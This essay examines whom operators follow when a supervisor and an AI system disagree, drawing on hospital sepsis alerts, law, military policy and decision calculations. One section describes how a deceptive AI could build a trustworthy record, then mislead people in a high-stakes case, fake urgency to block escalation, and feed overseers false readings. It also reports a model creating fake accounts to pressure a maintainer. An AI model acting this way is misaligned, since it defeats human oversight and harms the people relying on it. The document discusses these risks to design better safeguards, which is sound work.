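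A negative test means Beebe was probably right about the patient, though blood tests for infection aren't fully reliable. Drawing blood could still have been reasonable. A hospital may reasonably want to test many patients who turn out not to have sepsis, because missing a case is much worse than doing a needless test.

### Rank, access and discipline

| | Hart | Beebe |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what made the alert an order | The charge nurse, following a protocol | The protocol, as Beebe understood it |
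| What the nurse had to do | Give fluids | Draw blood |
| Danger the nurse saw in complying | Fluid in the lungs, possibly fatal | Some risk of infection, extra cost |
| Higher authority | A physician within earshot | A physician whose approval she needed |
| Discipline | None mentioned | Feared if she was wrong |
| What the nurse did | Refused | Complied |

Rank does not seem to decide such conflicts. Hart did not comply, although a superior stood in front of him repeating the order, while Beebe complied with what was, as far as the published account goes, a rule. Hofling's nurses were under less direct pressure than Hart, yet they were ready to give an excessive dose because an unknown doctor asked for it by telephone.

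Having somebody present who outranked both sides seems to have helped Hart, but the physician was there by chance. Hart hadn't called him or her, and the physician happened to hear the quarrel. Otherwise, Hart's refusal would have left the patient with no treatment for her blood pressure until somebody gave in. Beebe had a recognised way to reach a physician, but *Nurses vs. AI* doesn't say whether she tried it. Calling a physician takes a nurse's time and may lose her some goodwill, so she may decide that a blood test isn't worth the call.

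Discipline is the most obvious difference, and it fits the penalty model, in which an operator who is confident that the AI is wrong may still follow it because a mistaken override is penalized more than mistaken compliance. Beebe's compliance mainly harmed her patient, but she also described feeling moral distress about this.

But Hart thought that obeying could kill someone, while Beebe thought it would cause a small risk and some expense. Many people would refuse the first order and carry out the second whatever their employer's disciplinary policy, so the comparison can't show that fear of discipline explains the nurses' different choices.

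There is some evidence that Beebe's understanding of the rules was not unusual. National Nurses United, a nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24 per cent said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of these roughly 250 nurses, 17 per cent said they were allowed to override the algorithm, 31 per cent said they weren't, and 34 per cent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. So about 160 nurses, or roughly one in six of those surveyed, reported an objection that they could not act on alone.

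The union campaigns on the subject, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The question covered staffing as well as care, and the answers show only whether a nurse had ever disagreed with an AI, not how often or with what result. Still, 17 per cent is strikingly low given both hospitals' assurances that staff have the final say.

Operators can also comply without being pressured. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at Sparrow Hospital in Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. An observer couldn't tell such a nurse from Beebe, since both would draw the blood, the nurse out of automation bias or well-founded trust and Beebe under protest.

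### Who has to agree before anything happens

A protocol does more than tell nurses what to do about an alert. It also determines whose silence counts as consent. At some hospitals a clinician has to confirm the alert before treatment starts:

- Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) tells hospital nurses to notify a provider, meaning a doctor or another clinician who can prescribe, ask for direction and document the contact.
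- At Goshen Health, according to Infection Control Today (2026), a unit secretary takes the alert to a provider. The nurse starts the standard package of sepsis treatment only if the provider still suspects sepsis.
- American Nurse describes a protocol under which a specialist sepsis nurse checks the patient at the bedside within 15 minutes, before treatment starts.

Under the rule that Beebe described, by contrast, the nurse needed a physician's approval to ignore the alert but not to follow it. If a busy physician doesn't respond, an alert at Goshen leads to no treatment, so a patient with sepsis may wait, while a nurse's objection on Beebe's ward leads to a blood test that may be unnecessary. Someone designing a protocol for a fast and deadly condition might well prefer to risk the unnecessary procedure, at least where the first step is only a test. The argument is weaker for a step like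 giving fluids, which can do serious harm to the wrong patient.

Goshen's staff developed their procedure by trial and error, and they chose the secretaries because the secretaries were always at their workstations. This choice also affected authority, perhaps unintentionally. A secretary has no clinical opinion to defend, and the alert reaches the nurse as a provider's decision. A nurse who disagrees can then argue with a named person who has looked at the case and can give a reason.

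Some protocols require only that a nurse look at the patient, but even that can be costly. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He estimates that half are false positives and says the work pulls nurses away from patients already flagged as high risk. Suppose that each evaluation takes ten minutes. A hundred alerts would then take almost 17 hours, more than eight of them spent on false alarms. Whether that is too much depends on how many of the other fifty patients the nurses would have noticed anyway. (Kaiser says that decisions remain with its care teams and that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously.)

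In Mitchell's complaint, the conflict is between a policy that sends him to one patient and his own judgment, which would keep him with another patient the policy doesn't take into account. A rule about overriding alerts would miss this conflict, because he may not object to any single evaluation.

A hospital can also end a conflict by removing the system. In 2023 UC Davis began using BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe, who works there and represents the nurses' union, used a right in the union's contract to ask for a formal discussion before the devices arrived. The alerts were frequent and vague. She often responded to alarms and found no problem, and she thought managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the device after about a year. According to Beebe, nurses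 were noticing the sickest patients' decline faster than the sensor detected it. The hospital similarly said that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors. Neither she nor the hospital said that the union's objections decided the matter.

### Carrying the warnings upward at Duke

At Duke University Hospital, nurses had to persuade doctors to consider an AI system's warnings. The system, Sepsis Watch, uses deep learning to estimate which emergency patients are developing sepsis. Its developers trained it on about 50,000 hospital admissions and gave its output to rapid response nurses, a central team with experience of patients who suddenly get worse. DIHI, the Duke institute that built the system, says it taught these nurses to evaluate the output. When the system classified a patient as high risk, the nurse was supposed to telephone an emergency doctor immediately.

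Other hospitals have also sent alerts to nurses first. Wardi, a researcher on a project at one emergency department, explains in a report by Brooks that the department did so because nurses often have the most contact with patients. At Duke, however, the nurse making the call belonged to a central team and might know the patient mainly from a screen, while the doctor receiving the call was treating patients in the department. The nurse therefore did not outrank the doctor and often did not know the patient's condition any better.

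Before the project launched, Elish conducted about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation in two departments. She found that the developers already expected trouble over authority. One physician said that many doctors feared for their autonomy and disliked the idea of "robot-based medicine", and advised calling the system "predictive analytics" when introducing it. Physicians also worried about how nurses' jobs would change.

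Elish and Watkins describe in *Repairing Innovation* how the nurses who called doctors about risk scores had to mediate between professional ranks and do a good deal of emotional work. WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that doctors, many of them unused to taking direction from nurses, sometimes reacted with indifference or suspicion. They asked why the system had flagged the patient. Dina Sarro, who helped lead the nurses, had no good answer, because the developers had built in no explanation and could not have said exactly why the model made a given prediction.

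The nurses found several ways to make the calls go better. They read the patient's chart before telephoning so they could support the warning with clinical facts. A doctor who would dismiss a risk score might respond to a rising heart rate and a falling blood pressure. This fits what Elish had heard beforehand, that statistics persuade administrators while specific cases persuade clinicians. The nurses also avoided calling at certain times of day and learned to gauge whether a doctor was receptive to an algorithm's warning. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they drew on what they knew of people's schedules. PS News (2023) reports that they also saved up the alerts for one call a day.

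Elish and Watkins rightly complain that organisations undervalue such work, but some of these tactics had a drawback. Sarro said the nurses gathered information "to arm ourselves for that phone call", and someone who reads a chart expecting to have to defend a warning may be less likely to notice that the warning is wrong.

Waiting for a good moment to call also delays the alert. The developers designed the model to predict sepsis within the next 12 hours. If a nurse made one call a day, a patient flagged just after the call could wait nearly 24 hours for the next one, nearly twice that window. It isn't clear that anyone delayed a high-risk alert that long, and the nurses may have saved up only the less urgent ones.

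The nurses in effect faced conflicting demands. The protocol required them to call immediately, but the doctors, whose cooperation they would need again the next day, made clear that some calls were unwelcome. The nurses kept delivering the warnings but changed when and how they did it, neither defying the doctors nor following the protocol exactly. Some of Milgram's participants also compromised when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. They secretly gave lower shocks than he required, and some assured him that they were following the procedure.

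With no explanation of the system available, people made up their own. One nurse wrongly believed that it searched the records for keywords. A doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. Such beliefs can lead people to give a system more or less expert authority than its performance justifies. Mark Sendak, a leader of the project, found them concerning. His team rewrote the training and documentation after hearing from the nurses.

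Doctors kept the right to decide throughout. Sarro thinks the system ultimately improved sepsis care at the hospital, but neither she nor the researchers report how often doctors acted on a call or how often they were right to ignore one.

In *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025) worked with University Hospitals in Cleveland to study how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect whether physicians comply with the sepsis process. This is worth measuring because a physician may learn of an alert only through the nurse's response. However, complying with the process does not always mean treating the patient well. Fluids were part of the protocol in Hart's case, so a hospital that counted only completed steps could have scored his refusal and the physician's dopamine order as failures.

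### Warehouses and shops

Workers in many other jobs now receive instructions from algorithms while a human manager supervises them. Researchers have studied how these workers depart from the algorithms' instructions. *It Takes Two to Make It Right* cites, for example, a large field experiment by Sun and colleagues (2022) on warehouse workers' discretion to adjust an algorithm's instructions, and one by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) on merchants' power to override data-driven tools.

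Discretion of this kind involves only one person and one algorithm. A warehouse worker may instead face two conflicting instructions, one from a handset to pick the small items first and one from a manager to clear the pallets by the door. The worker's own opinion of the best order may hardly matter. Following the handset means disobeying the person who draws up the rota, while following the manager may lower a productivity score that the same manager, or someone more senior, will read next week. Override rates don't measure how many workers overrode the algorithm because a manager told them to.

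The hospital cases suggest checking whether managers in a warehouse or a delivery firm can change the software's instructions at their source, and whether workers can quietly follow both the manager's instructions and the software's. The charge nurse in Nevada could only insist on the alert or disregard it, but a warehouse manager who can re-enter the priorities does not need to give an order that conflicts with the handset's instructions. The Duke nurses quietly satisfied both instructions, and a warehouse worker might do the same by scanning two small items, clearing the pallets and then going back to the list. A company that looked only at the finished list would not see the conflict.

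### How often it happens, and why

Nobody can estimate from cases like these how often a nurse prevails, partly because both nurses told their stories to journalists who were writing about problems with hospital AI. Hart's case also rests on one published report. *Incident 1374* (2026), its entry in the AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms and near misses involving AI, gives the date of the magazine article because Hart placed the episode only "a few years" earlier.

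Reporters talk to nurses with complaints, so they hear about cases where the nurse was right and the software, or the protocol behind it, was wrong. A nurse who overrode a sepsis alert and lost the patient is unlikely to volunteer the story, and one who reluctantly followed an alert that proved correct may not think it worth telling. This biases the evidence in the opposite direction from the accident reports, which describe crews who ignored correct warnings.

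Hospital records could fill only part of the gap, because software can log an alert that a nurse dismisses but not an objection that a nurse drops when the charge nurse frowns, or never raises at all. To estimate how often the higher-ranking person prevails, somebody would have to record, for an ordinary series of alerts, whether the nurse disagreed, who made the final decision, and what later turned out to be wrong with the patient. The ethnographers at Duke were well placed to notice disagreements and who settled them, but 15 hours of observation before the launch, or even several days of shadowing nurses afterwards, would yield few open disputes.

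Causes are even harder to establish. Hart and Beebe differed in the danger they saw, the person or rule they faced and the discipline they expected, so we can't tell from these two cases how much each difference mattered. At Duke, the doctors might have resisted because of the callers' rank, the missing explanations or overwork.

A randomised trial can separate some of these. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, the SEPTIC trial, directed by researchers at Columbia University, assigned sepsis alerts to nurses, to prescribers, to both or to neither. An invented set of results shows what such a design can reveal:

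| | Prescriber gets no alert | Prescriber gets alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurse gets no alert** | 50% treated in time | 60% treated in time |
| **Nurse gets alert** | 55% treated in time | 75% treated in time |

Here, alerting the nurse adds 5 percentage points when the prescriber has no alert and 15 when the prescriber has one. The extra 10 points would suggest that a nurse's warning has more influence on a prescriber who has already seen the same warning from the software. At a hospital like Duke, where the alerts went to the nurses by design, an observer sees only the case in which the nurse is alerted and the prescriber is not, and can't compare it with the other three combinations.

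Even so, a trial of this kind sends everyone the same message, while nurses face the harder decision when messages differ. A hospital group could come closer to testing that situation by randomising which response to an alert requires a physician's approval. Nurses would need approval to act on an alert on some wards and to disregard it on others, with the same software and disciplinary policy on both. They would privately record whether they agreed with each alert before responding. If nurses who disagreed complied far more often on wards that required approval to disregard alerts, the protocol would be the likely reason, since chance alone had decided which nurses worked under it.

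## Designing a hierarchy in which the legitimate order prevails

A hospital that requires nurses to get a physician's approval before they disregard an alert has built a small hierarchy, whether or not anyone intended to. Laws and military policies on human control of AI offer little help in designing one deliberately, because they mostly require that some human be able to intervene and leave open whom an operator should follow when a supervisor and a system disagree.

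### European law

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, public services and medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

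Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

If the Act covered the pump monitor, whether the technician could disregard a shutdown instruction would depend on whom the plant had put in charge of oversight, which Article 26 lets employers decide. A plant could give the job to the shift supervisor, who could then order technicians to do whatever the screen shows. The supervisor could still override the system, as Article 14 requires, but the technician who had just felt the bearing could not.

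The stop button is also easy to misunderstand. It halts the AI system, not the equipment the system monitors. If the technician pressed it, the pump would keep running, as the supervisor ordered.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act settles one kind of disagreement. When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either person can therefore block action by disagreeing with the system, however senior the other is. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum, and it has no such rule for other high-risk systems. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, criticize current legislation more generally for not defining adequate human supervision.

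### American military policy

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions. A weapon that can't complete an attack as the commander and operator intend must break it off or get more input from the operator.

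The directive repeatedly refers to "commanders and operators" together, as if the two always agreed. It requires the system to yield to them but has no rule for an operator whose commander orders one thing while the system recommends another. Ordinary military law presumably fills the gap, since it requires subordinates to obey lawful orders and gives no authority to a targeting system's recommendations.

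The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes that ranking a little more explicit. In June 2026 it ordered the directive updated within 90 days, so that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". It defines a chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". An AI system isn't an individual in the ordinary sense, so it has no place in the chain. But this is a requirement for choosing systems, and it would give little help to an operator with two conflicting instructions.

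The department doesn't appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Senator Gallego (2026) had warned the defence secretary that a rapid update might curtail the judgement of commanders and operators. Meanwhile, a Senate panel has approved its own rules, which would require human supervision, a way to intervene, manual control as a fail-safe, and records of how a system selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. An investigator could use the records to find out whether an operator had followed a supervisor or the AI system, but the operator would still have to choose between them.

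In a statement reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department placed responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command" rather than with software. The statement does not explain how the two would share responsibility when the operator has disagreed with the chain of command.

Organisations therefore have to write most of the hierarchy themselves. Nobody has tested the measures below on operators who receive conflicting instructions from a supervisor and an AI, so the case for each rests on evidence from the closest situations that have been studied.

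### A precedence rule fixed in advance

A precedence rule moves the argument about who should decide from the middle of the night shift to a meeting where people have time to look at failure records. The plant's might look like this:

| What the technician sees | Whose instruction the technician follows |
|---|---|
| The monitor reports imminent bearing failure and the standby pump is ready | The monitor's: switch pumps |
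| The monitor reports imminent bearing failure and there is no standby pump | The supervisor's, once the technician has read out the alarm |
| The monitor reports ordinary wear | The supervisor's |
| The monitor has failed its own self-test | The supervisor's |

The rule in the first row also applies to the supervisor. A supervisor who orders the technician to ignore it exceeds the authority the plant has granted, much like an air traffic controller who tells a pilot to manoeuvre against a resolution advisory.

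Aviation provides the best evidence both that such a rule can be written clearly and that writing it isn't enough, because many pilots still respond to advisories late or wrongly. The Tupolev's crew also had a rule of a kind, but their documents contradicted one another.

A plant can easily check for this sort of confusion by showing several technicians the same twenty screens, separately, and asking whom they would follow for each. Wherever their answers differ, the rule is unclear or some of them don't know it. Adding exceptions may make the rule more accurate on paper, but it also gives technicians more to remember during a night shift.

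### One channel for commands

Operators can apply a precedence rule more easily if they can tell a command from advice at a glance. One way to make the difference clear is to let only people in the chain of command issue commands, through a channel the AI can't use, and to present everything from the AI as advice. The AI's message "Shut down pump 3" would become "Bearing failure likely; 7 of the last 10 such warnings were correct". In the one case where the plant has given the monitor priority, the screen should cite the rule so the technician knows the command comes from the plant.

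The wording of information about an AI's accuracy seems to matter. Vicente and Matute asked 175 students to play clinicians and classify tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. The task was easy, and the errors were noticeable. Students who read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time followed fewer of its bad suggestions than those who read that it was right 80 per cent of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about AI errors and bias also helped keep them from acquiring the AI's bias.

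In a third experiment, people who did the task alone made fewer errors than people who had the AI's help, even though the warning gave some protection. So a label reading "advice only" may weaken the effect of a bad suggestion without making people as accurate as if they had never seen it. These experiments did not include a supervisor, and a label may have less effect when a supervisor endorses the advice.

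The single channel also fails this way. The AI advises the supervisor, who passes the advice to the operator as a command, as the charge nurse in Hart's case did with a sepsis alert. The order still comes through the proper channel, but it gives a machine's estimate a human's authority. It would help if supervisors had to state the basis of a disputed order, such as "I've seen the repair log" or "I'm going by the monitor". A supervisor who gives the second answer still has the right to decide, but the technician now knows that the order adds no new evidence about the bearing.

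### Stopping where stopping is safe

When a supervisor and an AI disagree and stopping does little harm, the operator can stop while somebody finds out who is right. Most participants in Milgram's Experiment 15 stopped, though they may have wanted to anyway.

How sure of danger does an operator have to be before stopping? Let a needless stop cost *S*, let an unheeded danger cost *F*, and let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Stopping is better when

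*pF* > (1 − *p*)*S*, which means *p* > *S* / (*S* + *F*)

If a fire would cost ten times as much as a spoiled batch, the technician should stop whenever the chance of a fire is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

This can mean following the less accurate source. The AI in the earlier calculation is right in 69 of every 100 disagreements with the supervisor. The table gives the total harm from errors over 100 disagreements, assuming that the AI is equally reliable whether it recommends stopping or continuing. A needless stop counts as 1 and an unheeded danger as 10.

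| Who wants to stop | Always follow the AI | Always follow the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 31 needless stops, costing 31 | 69 unheeded dangers, costing 690 |
| The supervisor | 31 unheeded dangers, costing 310 | 69 needless stops, costing 69 |

Stopping is the cheaper policy in both rows, although in the second it means siding with a supervisor who is wrong more than two-thirds of the time. An organisation could write this into its precedence rule by letting either the supervisor or the AI system halt the work and requiring both to agree before it resumes.

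Stopping is not always the cautious choice. The pump cools a reactor, and without a standby pump, switching it off might be the most dangerous thing the technician could do. Engineers have to decide what the safe state is for each piece of equipment, and sometimes there isn't one.

Frequent stops also wear out people's patience. At the 9 per cent threshold, there are ten needless stops for every real danger. Operators who have lost ten batches to false alarms will be tempted to tape over the light, even if that ratio is worthwhile in theory.

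### Narrow delegation where it isn't

Two aircraft on a collision course cannot safely stop, and neither can a ship with a missile approaching. A missile 20 kilometres away and travelling at 700 metres a second arrives in under 29 seconds. An organisation facing such dangers can delegate the decision to the machine in advance, for a narrow set of conditions, and keep the power to withdraw the delegation. The machine's instruction then prevails because the organisation has made it legitimate.

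The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. It exempts systems that defend crewed platforms or occupied bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only materiel targets, such as incoming missiles. The operator must be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Officials must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets change substantially, so that approval for a narrow use does not extend to broader ones.

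A plant could copy this arrangement. It might let the monitor switch pumps by itself when vibration passes a fixed limit, and require a fresh decision whenever the vendor updates the software or the plant installs a different make of pump.

Some limits on delegation exist only as instructions to people. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. Under enough pressure, a commander could drop such a limit without changing the machine. An operator may also have the power to withdraw the delegation but too little time to use it. An operator who needs ten seconds to notice a mistake can't correct a machine that acts in two, but can switch it off before the next attack.

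### A supervisor with separate information

A supervisor who is supposed to decide has to be reachable and know something the AI doesn't. The controller in the Überlingen collision met neither condition, because his main telephone line was out of service and his radar showed the Boeing's descent too late to help.

Asking more people is no substitute for getting independent information. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. His sources all agreed, perhaps because everyone on the ridge was expecting the same attack.

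Ramos thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions between the sensors might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting a machine make the decision. At the plant, by contrast, the supervisor needs a way to contradict the monitor. A second vibration sensor that the monitor doesn't read would provide one, as would a repair log that fitters fill in by hand.

Supervisors tend to lose sources of information independent of the AI over time, because it is cheaper to send everything through one system. For example, a plant might connect a second sensor to the AI monitor to improve its accuracy, then replace the handwritten log with an AI-written summary. Each step can improve the AI while leaving the supervisor fewer grounds to disagree with it.

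### When it pays to escalate

When neither the operator nor the supervisor can settle the matter, they can call somebody else if there is time. The call is worthwhile if the errors it prevents would do more harm than the delay.

Return to the AI that is right in 69 of 100 disagreements, and assume now that every error does the same harm, *H*. Always following the AI produces 31 errors and always following the supervisor produces 69. Pausing to escalate costs *C* each time. If escalation always finds the right answer, then over 100 disagreements the costs are:

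- following the supervisor: 69*H*
- following the AI: 31*H*
- escalating: 100*C*

Escalating is the cheapest option when a pause costs less than 31 per cent of what a wrong decision would cost. If a wrong decision would cost £100,000, it is worth spending up to £31,000 on each pause.

However, a plant manager woken at two in the morning will sometimes be wrong. If the manager is right with probability *q*, each escalation has an expected cost of *C* + (1 − *q*)*H*, and escalating is better than following the AI only when *C* < (*q* − 0.69)*H*.

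| How often the third person is right | Most that a pause can cost and still be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 100% | 31% of the harm of an error |
| 90% | 21% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 69% or less | Never worthwhile |

A manager who reads the same sensor as the monitor, or who always backs the supervisor, may well fall into the last row. This calculation covers only accuracy. An organisation might still want to escalate a dispute, even if it loses some accuracy, so that a person with authority over both sides can take responsibility for the result.

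A pause can also do harm while it lasts. The pump keeps running during the technician's telephone call, as the supervisor wanted. Suppose one failing bearing in ten would seize during the call. As the AI is right 69 per cent of the time, the expected harm from the delay alone is about 7 per cent of the harm of an error (0.69 × 0.1), well below the 31 per cent limit. If half the failing bearings would seize, it is about 35 per cent, and the technician shouldn't wait.

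An escalation procedure therefore needs a time limit and a default action for when nobody answers. In Hart's case a physician happened to overhear the argument, and a hospital can't count on that. A procedure might give the technician two phone numbers and five minutes to reach someone, then require a switch to the standby pump if neither call is answered.

### An AI that chooses when to disagree

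These calculations assume that the AI's errors are accidents and are no more likely when the stakes are high. That is reasonable for a pump monitor with a worn sensor, but not for a deceptive AI, one that misleads people to bring about something they don't want. Such a system could build a good record by being accurate in most disputes, then mislead people in one where the stakes are high.

Let *W* be 1 when the AI is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let *H* now vary from case to case. The average harm from following the AI is

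E[*WH*] = E[*W*] E[*H*] + Cov(*W*, *H*)

The first term is the error rate multiplied by the average harm. The second term measures the extent to which the AI's errors fall on the harmful cases. The 69-and-31 sum omits the second term, which is correct only if that term is zero.

Suppose an error causes 1 unit of harm in 99 of the 100 disagreements and 1,000 units in the other, an average of 10.99. In both rows below, the AI is right 69 times and the supervisor 31 times.

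| How the AI's 31 errors fall | Harm from following the AI | Harm from following the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| At random (expected harm) | 341 | 758 |
| On the major case and 30 minor ones | 1,030 | 69 |

Following the AI goes from less than half as harmful to about fifteen times as harmful, with no change in its record. The plant couldn't detect the difference by counting past errors, because the deceptive system looks much like the honest one until the major case arrives.

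A deceptive AI could also undermine escalation. It could claim that the bearing will fail in thirty seconds, so that there seems to be no time to call the plant manager, or wait until the manager is on a flight. It could give the manager the same false readings it gave the technician. If a tired supervisor orders something disastrous that suits the AI, the AI could simply agree, and an escalation procedure triggered by disagreement would never start.

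In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model under test had created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. No comparable case involving industrial monitors has come to light, and most of them lack both the skills and the access to do this. But organisations are giving more capable systems wider jobs, and a hierarchy designed only for honest errors may not suit those systems.

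Some of the measures can be adapted. The organisation can require human confirmation for a fixed list of dangerous actions, whether or not anybody disagrees about them. In the example, that would mean one pause instead of a hundred, as long as people, not the AI, draw up the list. Staff can also check a random sample of the cases where everyone agreed, and get estimates of urgency from an instrument the AI doesn't control. None of this would reliably stop a system much better at planning than its overseers, but it removes the easiest ways of exploiting them.

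### Checking who sent the order

Operators need to be able to recognise a legitimate order before they can give it priority. Hofling's nurses were ready to act on an order from a stranger on the telephone, and routinely ringing back on the number in the hospital directory might have stopped them. Software can now imitate a particular person's voice, so even a familiar voice is weak evidence of who is calling.

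Authentication means checking that an order comes from the person entitled to give it. The operator can call the supervisor back, ask for a code word, or check for a digital signature that only the supervisor's device can produce. The AI system must not have access to any of these methods, or it could issue commands in the supervisor's name.

An outsider, such as a vendor, who could alter an AI system remotely would also have a way to direct its operators without belonging to their chain of command. The plant has the same problem if the pump monitor's manufacturer can lower the shutdown threshold without telling anyone. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

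But these checks only establish who gave the order. Ramos's order to fire, for example, was genuine. A supervisor misled by the AI will send a correctly signed but mistaken instruction, and the signature may make the technician less likely to question it. Checks also take time, so emergencies need a faster method agreed on beforehand.

### Protecting people who object

Operators won't escalate if they expect to suffer for it. The earlier model of blame, which used invented penalties of 10 for a mistaken override and 2 for mistakenly following the AI, illustrates how sensitive they might be to a penalty for escalating. If *c* is the penalty for calling the plant manager, calling has the lowest expected penalty for a technician whose confidence that the AI is wrong lies between *c*/2 and 1 − *c*/10.

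| Penalty for calling | Technicians who call |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Those 25% to 95% sure that the AI is wrong |
| 1 | Those 50% to 90% sure |
| 1.5 | Those 75% to 85% sure |
| 2 | None |

A sarcastic remark from the manager might be enough to move the plant down a row or two. The people in charge might not notice, because they could mistake the drop in calls for a drop in problems.

Protecting operators means not penalizing them for objecting, pausing or escalating in good faith, and judging their decisions by what they could have known at the time. The best evidence that this would matter comes from Kremer's experiment, in which managers cut the bonuses of people who had overridden an AI for good reasons. This evidence is indirect because nobody then removed the penalty in a real workplace to see what changed.

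The EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work already contains a rule of this kind for physical danger. Workers who face serious and imminent danger and can't contact their immediate superior must be able to take appropriate steps to avoid it. They may not be disadvantaged for doing so unless they were careless or negligent. This would protect a technician who shut down a burning pump while the supervisor was out of reach, but it doesn't cover cases where the supervisor can be reached and tells the technician to keep the pump running.

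Rules like these can't prevent every form of retaliation. A supervisor can give a technician who objects the worst shifts without mentioning the pump, and the motive would be hard to prove. Complete protection would be a mistake, though, because some objections are lazy or obstructive. Recording the technician's reason at the time, even in one line, helps to distinguish these objections from honest mistakes and prevents people from changing their accounts once they know what happened to the bearing.

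### Wrong orders and unlawful orders

An obvious objection is that supervisors are sometimes wrong, and operators who reliably follow the legitimate order will also follow it when it is mistaken.

The plant can set a rule that gives the monitor priority wherever the monitor has the better record, but it shouldn't let each technician decide which source to obey in each dispute. The outcome would then depend on who was on shift, and a persuasive AI would have a reason to target whoever was easiest to convince. The drawback of a set rule is that, between revisions, some technicians will carry out orders that they correctly believe to be mistaken.

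Unlawful orders aren't legitimate. NSPM-11's definition of the chain of command covers only lawful objectives. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a subordinate who commits a war crime on orders remains responsible unless they were legally obliged to obey, they didn't know the order was unlawful, and it wasn't manifestly unlawful.

An AI can help an operator recognise such an order. If a targeting system points out that a building is on the list of protected sites, an operator who then refuses to fire is relying on the law, and the AI has only supplied a fact. But the fact could be wrong, or a deceptive system could have invented it to stop a lawful order. The operator should therefore check the claim, for example by looking up the building on the original list, rather than accept the AI's conclusion that the order is illegal.

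It also makes sense to treat refusals and actions differently. The AI's warning can justify a pause while somebody checks, but it shouldn't authorise the operator to do something nobody in the chain of command has ordered. A gunner who holds fire because of a false warning can usually correct the mistake, which may not be possible after firing at a target that only the machine has chosen. Missile defence is again an exception, which is a reason to arrange that delegation beforehand.

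### Oversight on paper

Another objection is that the human may be in charge only in name. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that people can't do what most of them demand. Green thinks such policies can be worse than useless, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe and give officials and vendors a human to blame.

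Speed makes the problem worse. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. An officer who has to approve 100 recommended targets an hour has 36 seconds for each. Each approval is a legitimate order and prevails, but the machine has made almost all the decisions.

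Green argues that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review their case. Green does not conclude that the machine should decide. At the plant, Green's proposal would mean finding out how often supervisors who contradict the monitor are right before counting their approval as a safeguard.

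*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) is more hopeful. It argues that oversight is effective when the person responsible has enough power to affect the system and its results, suitable access to information about the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A switch might give the technician enough power, and a separate thermometer might provide the information. Exhaustion at the end of a double shift would undermine the technician's control over their own actions. A bonus scheme that punishes overrides would undermine their intentions, because it gives them a reason to care more about blame than about the pump.

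These conditions help find weak points, but an organisation can easily persuade itself that it meets them. The same will be true of Article 14. An employer can show that it has a stop button, a training certificate and a named person on the rota, and still not know what that person would do under pressure from a supervisor.

### Drills that stage the conflict

The most direct way to find out whose instruction operators will follow is to stage the conflict in a drill. A supervisor gives an order, the AI contradicts it, and an observer records whom the operator obeys and how long it takes. Hofling's experiment was more or less a drill, and it showed why asking people isn't enough, since most of the nurses who were only asked said they would refuse the order.

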